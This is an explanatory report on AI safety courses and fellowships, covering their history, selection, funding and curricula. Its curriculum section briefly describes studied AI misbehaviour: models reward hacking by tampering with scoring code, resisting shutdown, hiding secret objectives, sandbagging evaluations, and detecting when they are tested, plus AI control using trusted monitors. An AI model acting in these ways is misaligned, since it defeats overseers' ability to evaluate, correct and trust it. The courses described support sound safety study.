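# Teaching AI Researchers About AI Risk: Courses, Training and Evidence of Their Effects

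## What the courses are for and how they began

AI safety courses teach people about the large-scale harm that artificial intelligence might cause, and about the technical and policy work that could prevent it. Their students include people who build or study AI systems and people who want to help write the rules for AI. In the usual introductory course today, a small group meets to discuss a fixed reading list. This format goes back to a trial with ten participants at the start of 2021, though a few university classes covered the subject before then.

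The organisers have always wanted to do more than inform people. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit later founded by the people behind the early courses, said its purpose was to get more people working on some of the world's most pressing problems, and doing so in an informed way. A course serves that purpose only if its graduates do something they would not otherwise have done. Most people who apply for an AI safety course already care about AI safety, so the fact that many of them later work in the field is, by itself, weak evidence that the course changed what they did.

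### Four terms

*AI risk* is the possibility that AI systems cause large-scale harm, through misuse, through accidents, or because a system acts against human intentions. Computer break-ins are one example. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. By July 2026, new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities (flaws that an intruder can exploit) that people find in some critical software by more than 1000%, according to Casper and Mindermann (2026) in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The software's owner can use the same discovery to fix the flaw, so the damage depends on whether the fix comes before an attack, which nobody knows in advance. The word "risk" reflects this uncertainty and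 covers both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

*AI safety* is research and practice aimed at reducing such harm. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only internet access, set both the same task, and measure how much further the first group gets. If the task resembles a step towards making a biological weapon, a developer can use the result to judge whether the model needs stronger safeguards before release.

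People disagree about what "AI safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms and privacy. They also show that many people in the field speak as if it covered only catastrophes that future systems might cause. The choice of definition affects any count of people who have "studied AI safety", because a researcher who has worked on algorithmic bias for ten years has studied it in the broad sense but may be a complete beginner in the narrow one.

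*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. For example, if people rate a chatbot's answers during its training and tend to prefer the flattering ones, the training will push the chatbot towards flattery, even when the flattery is false or harmful. The developers wanted a helpful assistant but rewarded something slightly different. Researchers call this failure sycophancy, and it is one of the milder alignment failures.

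*AI governance* means the laws, standards, company policies and institutions that shape how AI is built and used. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated a "frontier AI safety framework" in 2025. In these frameworks, companies commit in advance to particular precautions if their models reach particular levels of capability. The frameworks remain largely voluntary, though a few legal regimes have begun to require some of these practices.

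### Why an expert may be a beginner

None of this comes automatically with training in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Machine learning researchers know how to choose data, design a model, train it and measure the results on a test. They can do this well for a whole career without asking who might misuse the model, or how anyone would notice if it behaved well only while being tested.

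Even students who planned to work on AI safety used to spend most of their time on other subjects. In August 2016 the AI researcher Jan Leike wrote *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016), a study guide for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It listed mostly textbooks, on subjects such as statistics, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), game theory and formal logic. It advised doctoral students to gain expertise first and turn to safety later, for instance in the last year or two of the doctorate. This was sensible advice for students who already planned to work on safety, but others on the same programme would have finished their doctorates without turning to it.

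Another reason, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, is that a discipline's boundaries shape what its members are expected to read. If a researcher's colleagues and reviewers consider safety somebody else's field, the researcher faces no penalty for not knowing about it.

### Four kinds of training

Introductory courses last from a few days to a few months. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* takes about 30 hours, spread evenly over six days or six weeks. Each unit consists of two or three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour video call with around eight other participants and a facilitator, who leads the discussion but may not lecture. BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* follows the same format but is slightly shorter and more general. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses people at all or almost all mental tasks.) BlueDot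 says it has more than 10,000 alumni.

Because the curriculum is public, other groups can run it. AI Safety Montréal's free *AGI Strategy course* takes 10 to 12 people through BlueDot's readings in person on five Monday evenings in November and December 2026. Whether held in person or online, the course is meant to orient participants. Thirty hours is enough to learn the main arguments and who works on what, but far too little to learn machine learning.

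University courses for credit are more demanding and usually require students to know the mathematics already. *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) describes a Harvard graduate course that met for nearly three hours every Thursday in autumn 2025 and required proofs, probability, information theory and the basics of machine learning. The course covered technical questions and the effects of AI on society. Such courses predate the introductory ones. *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (DeChant, 2018) describes a spring 2018 class at Columbia University on engineering AI to stay within safety, ethical and legal limits, and on AI's possible economic and political effects.

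A research fellowship usually comes later in the sequence. Participants work on a project under an experienced mentor for weeks or months, typically with a stipend, and should finish with a piece of real research. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory on a personal website, lists programmes open to people from outside the usual academic and company pipelines. Most require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning, but the directory also includes a paid residency of six weeks to six months at the AI company Anthropic for established technical leaders.

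Senior researchers rarely sign up for a beginners' discussion group, so a few organisations have contacted them directly. The non-profit Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 machine learning professionals a week and offered each a private call. About 2.3% responded. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff spoke with 311 people. Calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of people had only one. Of these calls, 179 came from emails to authors at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main machine learning conferences. Staff introduced the catastrophic risks from AI, related safety research to the person's specialism, and suggested jobs, funding or further study. Arkose then closed because it could not raise money.

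So "AI safety training" can mean a half-hour phone call or six months in a research group. The success rate of one kind of training is therefore almost no help in estimating the success rate of another.

### Learning AI safety before 2021

People who wanted to learn the subject in the 2010s worked through reading lists. Besides Leike's list, they could use *Introductory resources on AI safety research* by the researcher Victoria Krakovna, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, republished in February 2016. Krakovna (2016) pointed readers to the publication lists of several research institutes and to individual researchers' blogs.

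By 2020 the standard advice to newcomers was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss technical work, and to talk to researchers. Neither worked well. The posts were in no particular order, and a beginner could not easily tell a seminal piece from a half-baked idea. The conversations took up a great deal of researchers' time, since they explained the same basic concepts in call after call. This approach also favoured confident people, because many others did not want to ask an expert an elementary question and never got in touch.

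One serious attempt to do better, an online AI safety course called RAISE with its own lectures and diplomas, had already failed. More than 80 volunteers signed up to write material, but most did not show up consistently. According to the founder's account, *RAISE post mortem*, the project had money for about one full-time person and never more than two months' funding in hand, until it moved to cheap shared accommodation and grew to about four full-time people. It stopped in 2019, after roughly two years of work, when one research organisation declined to continue its support and a grant-making fund turned down an application.

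Leong (2019), in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, gave a different reason for the closure: the project's attempt at a study had shown no significant improvement. The two accounts are compatible, since a disappointing trial would help explain the funders' reluctance, but the founder's account does not mention the trial.

### The Cambridge trial

In 2020, the AI safety community in Cambridge, England, was a reading group that met to discuss papers and blog posts. The group had not settled whether attendees needed to know machine learning. Newcomers could not follow the discussions and did not come back, so the group stayed small, and experienced members kept going over the same introductory ideas.

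In November 2020, Dewi Erwan discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, who offered to draw up a structured curriculum. Erwan was an organiser at the Cambridge group for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Ngo was then a doctoral student at Cambridge. He had been a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, and by 2022 he worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI (Filan, 2022, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*). The original idea was only something like an entry course for the Cambridge reading group.

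They tried it first on ten people who led AI safety groups around the world. From January to March 2021, Ngo and another safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, each led five of them through seven weeks of readings and discussion. The trial was partly a rehearsal for the ten, who were to lead discussion groups in later rounds. It was a good way to find out which readings worked, but because the participants already ran AI safety groups, it was a poor test of whether beginners could learn from them.

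Ngo revised the curriculum heavily, and in late May 2021 the organisers opened applications for an online summer round, open to anyone. Erwan expected about 50 applicants, but between 230 and 268 people applied (the organisers' accounts differ). Lockdowns may have helped, since many people were at home looking for things to do online. Even so, many people had clearly been interested in AI safety and lacked a way to pursue it. By the end of the year Ngo was advertising a third round, in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, mainly to people with a background in mathematics, computing or machine learning. The first half of the course covered the reasons for worrying about AGI, and the second half covered proposed technical solutions.

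In November 2021, the founder of RAISE added a note to its post mortem about why the Cambridge organisers had succeeded where RAISE had not. The founder concluded that money and seniority had little to do with it. The Cambridge organisers used existing readings, while RAISE had tried to write its own, which is far more work. The founder wondered why neither they nor anyone around them had thought of using existing readings.

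That must be a large part of the answer, but probably not all of it. Reusing other people's writing saves work only if the organiser can judge which twenty or thirty readings, out of thousands, are worth a stranger's time. Habryka, one of the people who replied to Leong in 2019, had doubted RAISE precisely because its team seemed to have no experience of alignment research. Ngo and Hubinger had that experience.

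### Two early objections

Some people already in the field thought the course unnecessary. They said serious people could learn from the original papers and posts, as they themselves had done. Leong had listed this objection in 2019, before the course existed, among the possible reasons for doubting RAISE, writing that "anyone capable of significantly contributing wouldn't need an on-ramp". A commenter on *Why were people skeptical about RAISE* more or less agreed, and gave a better argument, that the most valuable contributions would come from people who ask questions nobody has thought to ask, which is hard to teach. Another commenter supported helping new people get up to speed, and was unenthusiastic only about courses in advanced mathematics, which already existed.

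The Cambridge organisers agreed that someone willing to dig through the sources alone and rebuild the arguments from first principles would probably make a good researcher. They also agreed that it made little sense to teach large numbers of people when few places existed for them to go next. But they argued that even very able people waste time assembling their own curriculum, and that without a recognised reading list, self-taught newcomers may never find the most important work. They added that the field could not grow with only the few people who would teach themselves.

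On the whole, the organisers have the stronger case. The objection depends on the assumption that the old route selected for talent. It certainly selected for spare time, stubbornness and a willingness to pester experts, which only partly overlap with research talent. The objectors had also all come through that route themselves, so they were badly placed to notice who had given up. However, the commenter's argument about originality still stands. A course can teach someone to understand what others have proposed, but the Cambridge trial did not test whether it could do more. Nobody compared course participants with similar people who read alone, so the claim that courses save time rests on its plausibility and on what participants said afterwards.

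The other objection was that a course teaching people to take AGI seriously as a powerful technology might inspire some of them to build it before anyone knows how to make it safe. The organisers thought this was a reasonable worry in 2021, when few people had considered that AGI might be within reach. But they replied that most applicants expressed a real interest in working on safety, not just in learning what AGI could do. They also argued that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, AGI was in the news so often that a course added little to the attention it got. They admitted that these answers did not satisfy everyone.

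Neither answer is sufficient. Applicants to a safety course have good reason to say they are interested in safety, and their interests may change within two years. The answer about ChatGPT is convincing on publicity, but it can't justify the 2021 rounds, which ran before ChatGPT was released. It also leaves out the other things a course provides, such as contacts and a way into employment. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* advertises that alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies also employ many safety and governance researchers, as Ngo's own career shows, so the list of employers doesn't show whether alumni do that work or help build the systems.

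The course taught little technical skill, which weakens the objection. About forty hours of reading and discussion over eight weeks cannot turn anyone into a machine learning engineer, and most of the participants who could have gone on to build AGI were already able to before they applied. The course could still have made them more or less inclined to do so. Finding out would require knowing which jobs the graduates took and which they would have taken without the course.

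## Who takes the courses, how they are selected and who pays

BlueDot Impact had at least 10,000 alumni as of late 2026, according to its *About us* page. This counts everyone who has taken any of its courses, including those on biosecurity, so fewer people have studied AI safety or governance. The total has grown quickly from just over 5,000, the figure BlueDot gave when it had raised $35 million, probably about a year earlier.

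BlueDot does not define "taken", and the number probably includes people who started and then dropped out. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro* reports that 67% of participants in that round attended the eighth session and 50% handed in a project. The current courses are shorter, which may have helped more people finish.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is much smaller and requires more of participants. The non-profit Kairos runs it as a part-time online research fellowship in which people, called mentees, spend three months on a project. Kairos (2026) expected to accept well over 500 mentees in the latest round, compared with the 309 it reported for autumn 2025. Neither number is a count of people who finished their projects.

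Kairos also runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, which funds and mentors students who organise AI safety groups at their universities. It supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025, and over 100 organisers per semester by 2026. Kairos put the wider network at nearly 100 groups in autumn 2025 and had given them more than $1.4 million, or roughly $14,000 per group. These figures exclude students who only attend meetings, and there seems to be no count of them.

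Adding the three programmes together would count some people twice, because BlueDot encourages its graduates to apply for fellowships such as SPAR.

### Who the participants are

Participants in BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course ranged from school pupils to professors. Jones (2024) reports in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions, undergraduates 5.9 and school pupils 4.5. Doctoral students were the most likely to complete a project that BlueDot rated as high-quality, at 27%, compared with 6% of postdoctoral researchers and professors. Jones, who helped to run the course, does not give the size of each group, so the balance between students and professionals is unknown.

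Most participants came from rich countries. Among the participants BlueDot considered strongest, 94% came from countries with a GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of the others. Jones suggests possible reasons for the gap, including better schooling, more free time and more reliable internet.

Many participants already had some link to the field. About 60% of those accepted had applied on someone's recommendation. The effective altruism community referred 20% of accepted participants, 80,000 Hours referred 15%, and a handful of fellowships, research organisations and video makers, most of them concerned with AI safety, referred another 5%. So around 40% came through people who were probably already worried about AI. The true share may well be higher, since BlueDot did not classify the referrals for a further 20%.

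These figures are nearly three years old, and the applicants may have changed since. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. According to Kairos, many people said their interest was prompted by recent events, such as the arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. BlueDot Impact has also sought people from new professions. Within two months of launching its *AGI Strategy* course, it had attracted 15 company founders who had each raised at least $1 million.

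There seems to be no published figure for how many participants in any of these programmes are working machine learning researchers, as opposed to students or people hoping to change career. BlueDot Impact lists researchers, engineers and people early in their careers among the intended participants of its technical course, but this does not show how many researchers enrol.

The 2024 data give a very rough lower limit on the number of postdoctoral researchers and professors. If 6% of them completed a high-quality project, there were at least 16, because one person out of 15 or fewer would round to 7% or more. However, they could have come from any discipline, and researchers at companies would presumably have been counted as professionals instead.

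Established researchers are probably a small share of participants, since these programmes are mainly aimed at people who want to move into AI safety. Reaching other researchers took direct outreach such as Arkose's.

### From advertisement to first meeting

BlueDot's 2024 reviews report that its March advertisements on LinkedIn did badly. Only 14% of the people who applied through them got in, the lowest share for any source, and a third of those dropped out, compared with 17% of all participants. The numbers were small, and early results for June suggested that LinkedIn had worked at least ten times better per dollar than in March. In June BlueDot also advertised on Twitter, Reddit, Blind (an anonymous forum for employees, popular in the technology industry) and DEV Community (a site for programmers), and it added Facebook and Instagram for the next round.

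Applicants then filled in a form, and staff based most decisions on its three open questions. Staff had asked for answers of about four sentences, but raised the limit to seven after some applicants felt unable to explain themselves (Jones, 2024, *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*). They also stopped asking which university applicants had attended, because the answer did not predict much.

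Staff scored each application on several criteria, then used some personal judgement to rate it on a five-point scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". After a second look, they usually admitted everyone with either kind of "yes" and some neutral applicants, who made up a quarter of the course. The number of facilitators limited the number of places.

Every applicant had a decision within nine days of the deadline, and most had one within two. Accepted applicants confirmed their place by sending BlueDot the hours they were free, and a scheduling program grouped them by availability and experience. Of those who confirmed, 93% attended the first meeting.

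The share of applicants admitted has varied. In 2022 the organisers offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, about three quarters. For March 2024 Jones gives admission rates only by source, ranging from 14% for people who came from LinkedIn advertisements to 63% for those who came from LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers post.

Facilitators singled out 11% of the "strong yes" participants as especially promising, against 5% of the rest. But the "strong yes" group was no more likely to attend regularly, and its slightly higher rate of good projects (14% against 12%) could easily be chance. These results make the scoring look poor, though the test was harsh because BlueDot could only compare people it had admitted, which left out the applicants with the lowest scores. However, when Jones looked up a few rejected applicants, some had since entered AI safety or were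 seriously trying to, so the process certainly missed people.

BlueDot now asks for clear evidence of motivation. BlueDot Impact's *Avoid technical AI safety application mistakes* draws on about 1,000 applications to the current technical course. Strong applicants named specific catastrophic risks that worried them and understood how developers train language models. They also showed they would act on what they learned, for instance by having organised a reading group or set aside time to change career. Applicants did not need a computing degree, and people from philosophy, policy, biology and business have got in.

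Selecting applicants for both technical skill and commitment makes sense for an organisation that wants to fill jobs in AI safety, but it is less suited to changing the minds of AI researchers. Someone who has trained language models for years and doubts that they could cause a catastrophe would easily pass the technical part but might well fail on commitment. Selecting for commitment also makes graduates' later careers weaker evidence that the course works.

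SPAR leaves the choice to its mentors. Applicants answer some general questions and then some specific to each project, and each mentor picks from the people who applied to theirs. Projects vary enormously in popularity: in autumn 2025 one received 249 applications and another received five. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives the chances of getting any place in that round:

| Number of projects applied to | Share of applicants who got a place |
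|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 33% |

SPAR uses these figures to encourage people to apply widely. That is probably good advice, although people who send ten applications may also be keener or better qualified than people who send one. SPAR also tells applicants that many past mentees did not meet all of the stated requirements.

Getting in has probably become harder since then. If the 6,000 applications for the latest round came from 6,000 different people, about one in ten will get a place. Kairos says that many of the additional applications are weaker, though the number of good ones has also risen, and that it has had to automate much of the screening. Some years ago, BlueDot Impact tested whether GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, could help assess applications, but it has since archived the project.

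### Open courses and selective ones

Anyone can learn the basics without applying. BlueDot Impact offers a free introduction of about 90 minutes that people take alone, at any time. In 2024 people could also read the full curriculum of its alignment course without signing in.

The group courses require applications partly because each group needs a leader. The *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, follows a textbook, but participants in its November 2025 round had to apply a month ahead and commit to at least five hours a week. Experts could ask to skip the opening week on the fundamentals of AI.

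Some programmes expect applicants to have taken an introductory course. ML4Good (2026), which runs nine-day residential camps for about 20 people, looks for applicants who have taken a first step such as a BlueDot or university course. ML4Good is still among the easier programmes to enter. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a guide that sorts programmes by stage, puts it in the "low bar" group with BlueDot's introductory courses, one stage below SPAR.

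Rejected applicants can still read most of the course material, but they miss the chance to meet people through the course. BlueDot Impact looks for promising participants during its technical course, introduces them to hiring managers and the heads of fellowships, and gives some of them money for a project. Selection therefore affects who gets these contacts more than who learns the arguments.

### Who pays

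Participants pay little or nothing. ML4Good asks them to cover their own travel but offers some help to those who need it. BlueDot's courses are free. According to BlueDot Impact's *Programs*, its most intensive programme, an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco in early 2027, will also cover flights, housing and food.

BlueDot considered charging in 2024, partly to depend less on grants and partly to find out whether people valued the course. It asked people what price would be too high and what price would be low enough to make them doubt the course's quality. The answers didn't help it set a price. Some people would pay at most $85, while others would have distrusted anything under $500. Graduates valued the course far more than applicants did, but they had already taken it. Several potentially strong participants, especially students and civil servants, said that a fee would keep them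 out. Jones reports that BlueDot decided against asking for payment upfront.

Donors pay instead. Each place cost the organisers £440 in 2022. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support (2024)* (2024) announced about $5 million for BlueDot over two years. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, changed its record in February 2025 and now lists that grant at $2.5 million in *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024). It also lists a later, much larger grant of $25.6 million over three years.

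Even with the lower figure for the first grant, the two grants total $28.1 million, about 80% of the roughly $35 million BlueDot Impact had raised before its most recent growth. Its total has since doubled to $71 million, and it is less clear who gave the rest. BlueDot has also awarded $12.6 million in grants to people who want to change career or start a project. It has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year.

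Kairos also depends on Coefficient Giving, from which it raised $50 million in 2026 to cover two years. The money pays for SPAR, Pathfinder, workshops, a residency, a new programme to help people start organisations, and a larger staff, so dividing it by the number of mentees would not give a meaningful cost per person.

### Few donors and a shared network

Funding is similarly concentrated across AI safety. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on guesswork, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave the field $400 million in 2025, nearly three quarters of the money from all the funders in the digest. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed an estimated $60 million.

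This is partly because Coefficient Giving started funding AI safety over a decade ago, when very few other philanthropists took an interest. There were so few people in the field that it mostly paid for training and early research centres, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025). Its share may fall to a little over half in 2026, based on the digest's forecasts, mainly because Longview is growing and the OpenAI Foundation has begun to give. But the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so some of the new money will come from an organisation with a financial interest in a company whose products the courses discuss.

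A donor of this size can influence a programme's strategy as well as its budget. In announcing its $50 million, Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans". The advice may have been excellent, but if it was mistaken, several programmes could make the same mistake at once, and there are few other donors to fund a programme that disagrees.

In March 2024, BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants from LessWrong and 58% from 80,000 Hours, but only 15% from Rational Animations, a YouTube channel with a broader audience. Staff did not score applicants on where they had heard of the course. Jones thought applicants from the first two sources were more likely to share BlueDot's way of thinking about AI safety and to have considered how they could help.

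The LessWrong applicants may simply have been better. Of those who took part, 30% completed a high-quality project, more than twice the usual rate. But BlueDot judged projects partly on their relevance to AI safety, which again favours people who know the field. Of the few participants from Rational Animations, 45% missed at most one session, the highest share from any source, and only 9% dropped out. This is some evidence that BlueDot could have accepted more of them, although with a 15% acceptance rate, those who got in were probably quite committed.

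Grantmakers face the same temptation to favour people they already know of. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it), one grantmaker explains that applicants exaggerate and sometimes lie, so a record of good work is safer evidence. The grantmaker admits that relying on past work gives well-known people more than their ideal share of funding and makes the field insular.

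The teaching can also become narrower if most newcomers learn from one reading list, because they will all miss whatever its editors left out. This is a drawback of sending everyone to BlueDot. People who plan local courses are often asked why they don't just do that, and reasonably so, because writing a good curriculum takes a lot of work.

BlueDot has acknowledged some of these problems. In the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), its product manager, Li-Lian Ang, discussed how the organisation tries to reduce exclusion, elitism and echo chambers. Ang also described a broader approach to risk that covers the concentration of wealth and power, terrorism, and the loss of human oversight in areas such as warfare.

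Other responses have been more practical. Jones decided not to use an applicant's country in admissions, partly because it seemed unfair. BlueDot also offered participants up to £30 each for a better microphone, and seven people claimed £261 in total. Its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, wants to recruit from new groups. *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, a mentor page for the MATS research fellowship, suggests groups such as elite military units, winners of mathematics olympiads and product managers at fast-growing start-ups. These recruits would come from outside the usual network but would not be a cross-section of the public. Kairos plans workshops for mid-career professionals. Neither BlueDot nor Kairos has published figures that would show whether its mix of participants has become broader.

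Course organizers also have a reason to be fairly selective. A reader who commented on Kairos's announcement asked how it would prevent its trainees from helping AI companies move faster. Someone who runs a university group replied that Kairos screens hard for people who actually care about making AI go well. If so, Kairos is less likely to train people who go on to speed up AI development, but also less likely to admit a machine learning researcher who is curious about the risks and has not yet decided whether to believe in them.

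## What introductory courses teach about AI safety and governance

An introductory course has room for only a small fraction of what has been written about AI safety. The readings that organisers choose spread widely because other groups copy them. In autumn 2025 TAISI, a student group in Toronto, described its readings as almost a copy of BlueDot's. BlueDot allows this within limits. *Running versions of BlueDot Impact's courses* (2026) includes a sample advertisement for a university group that follows BlueDot's readings and runs its own discussions.

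### How organisers build a curriculum

Course designers usually set learning objectives first and then look for readings that help participants meet them. A typical example is *Outer Alignment*, a session plan from MAIA, a student group at MIT. It introduces the gap between the goal people intend and the imperfect measure they train a system to pursue, then lists what participants should be able to do by the end of the week.

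BlueDot Impact's AI alignment course has a session called "What is AI alignment?", which is meant to explain the problem that the rest of the course tries to solve. In the *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, staff judged that this session met its objectives poorly and that the objectives themselves were unclear. It was also the only session whose readings participants did not rate above 4 out of 5 on average.

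Organisers also ask for advice on their courses. Ngo invited readers of *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* to suggest readings and exercises. By 2025 the process had become more formal. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* reports that staff interviewed more than 50 experts before redesigning all the courses, and that they planned to hire a specialist to design and run each one. They did this because they had concluded from o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, that AI progress had sped up.

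Participants' ratings guide revisions once a course is running. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reports that 6,118 ratings of the core readings averaged 4.35 out of 5. Videos averaged slightly higher, at 4.5. An article about the chip maker Nvidia averaged only 3.7, and BlueDot dropped it. An explainer on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a model performs internally, scored equally low, but the course needed something on the subject, so BlueDot asked for a better introduction.

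BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) announced a new session on robustness (making a model withstand deliberate attempts to misuse it), unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and control. Participants had asked for the first two topics, and control had not fit well in the week on governance. BlueDot also wanted the course to have eight sessions, like most of its other courses.

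According to BlueDot Impact's *Alignment participant user interviews*, people often got stuck on a paper and asked an AI model to explain it. Some found that the model made things up, particularly if they had not given it the paper. They preferred the explainers BlueDot had written, and some wanted one for every week.

Ratings can reasonably identify a boring article, but they do not measure whether participants understood it or whether its argument is sound. They also do little to distinguish good readings from adequate ones when nearly every reading scores above 4. In March 2024, participants who gave very low ratings complained about as often that a text was too easy as that it was too hard. Ratings of later readings came only from participants who had stayed in the course, and only 74% attended the last session before the project phase.

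### BlueDot's technical course

The current *Technical AI Safety* course has six units. BlueDot Impact expects participants to know roughly how developers train language models, and offers a two-hour course for those who don't.

Unit 1 explains why it is hard to build AI safely. BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* starts by explaining alignment and specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal in a way nobody wanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* then gives examples of advanced models doing this, such as by tampering with the code that scores their work. Another reading covers the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

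Unit 2, *Training safer models*, covers whether training can make a model safe. By BlueDot Impact's estimates, it is the longest unit, with almost three and a half hours of preparation. It begins with the training data. *Deep Ignorance*, one of the readings, describes an experiment in which researchers removed text on dual-use topics, those with both peaceful and harmful applications, before training. They wanted to test whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would be harder to tamper with. Existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training, rarely survive more than a few dozen steps of further training by someone trying to undo them.

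The unit then covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for making chatbots behave as intended. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. BlueDot Impact uses *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* to show the weakness of this method. *The True Story* describes how a coding error at OpenAI reversed the score, so training rewarded an early language model for the text that people rated worst. The last part of the unit covers methods for tasks that people cannot easily judge. BlueDot Impact assigns *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's lengthy plan for preventing severe harm, for this part.

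Unit 3 covers how to tell whether a model is dangerous. A model may be able to do something harmful without being inclined to, so evaluators have to test for both ability and inclination. BlueDot Impact's *Detecting danger* pairs *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure* with a paper on whether models resist being shut down to preserve themselves or only because their instructions are ambiguous. Participants also spend an hour studying how a company of their choice tests its models for safety. Those who choose Anthropic read its policy on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, as well as the system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which describe each model and its test results.

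Unit 4 covers how a model arrives at its answers. BlueDot Impact's *Understanding AI* introduces mechanistic interpretability in 35 minutes of reading and video, including a piece attacking the whole field. The more practical half has an hour of reading, which covers probes, small programs that look for a particular signal in a model's internal activity, and includes *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which researchers gave a model a secret goal and others tried to discover it. Another version of BlueDot Impact's outline reverses Units 3 and 4, so neither seems to depend much on the other.

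Unit 5 is about limiting harm if all of this has failed. BlueDot Impact's *Minimising harm* covers AI control, which means using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. For example, a weaker but more trustworthy model can check a stronger model's work and refer anything suspicious to a person. Participants also read about filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The unit then turns to society's defences, with readings on AI-enabled coups, pandemics, infrastructure collapse, and the gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government.

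Unit 6 covers what participants should do next. BlueDot Impact's *Start contributing* includes a guide for software engineers on making a first contribution in under a week, and each participant writes a one-page plan.

People who train language models professionally will already know much of Unit 2. Unit 5 is more likely to be new to them, because ordinary machine learning work seldom treats the model as a possible adversary. The course is now open to a broader range of technical people than before. An older description, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, discouraged general machine learning engineers who wanted common techniques for making systems safer. The course was then meant for people interested in alignment research, whereas BlueDot now lists engineers among its main audiences.

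### MIT's syllabus and two textbooks

MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no work outside the weekly meetings, apart from an introduction to machine learning that people take at their own pace. It covers many of the same topics as BlueDot's course, including control, interpretability and evaluations.

MAIA gives more time to the older theory. One week covers outer alignment, or whether developers have specified the right goal, and the next covers inner alignment, or whether the trained system has adopted that goal. A system could instead learn a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards in training. A later week covers instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gain power and avoid shutdown. MAIA also includes a week on law and policy, which covers tort law (the rules for suing someone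 who has caused harm) and American restrictions on exporting chips to China.

MAIA's syllabus changes from term to term. In spring 2026, its week on interpretability and evaluations taught general methods for testing and auditing models. By summer, the week's description had changed to include evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that it is being tested) and the detection of deceptive AI.

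Some introductory material comes as a textbook rather than a list of essays by different people. The Center for AI Safety describes its textbook, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, as a non-technical introduction. The first chapter covers four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, a race between developers, careless organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. It runs to about 50 pages and is followed by about 60 pages on how AI works, before the book turns to the safety of individual systems. The section on careless organisations explains how a company's habits and incentives cause accidents, a subject on which BlueDot's technical course has very little.

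The AI Safety Atlas, by the French research centre CeSIA, is closer to a reference work, and its chapters are literature reviews. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025) covers evaluations, including several reasons to distrust them. A test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. And companies have an incentive to present ordinary improvements as safety work. A machine learning researcher who wants to start working on evaluations would probably learn more from this chapter than from BlueDot's 40 minutes of reading on the subject.

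*Self-study*, an online directory of courses, describes the Atlas as a structured narrative in which each concept builds on earlier ones. A list of essays by twenty people can't have that structure, and beginners have to work out for themselves when two writers use a word differently. But the list is much easier to keep up to date, because its editor can replace one article in an afternoon.

### Governance courses

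BlueDot Impact's participants, including those who go on to the technical course, usually start with *AGI Strategy*, which takes about 25 hours. BlueDot wants people to finish with a view on which threats matter most and what they personally could do about them.

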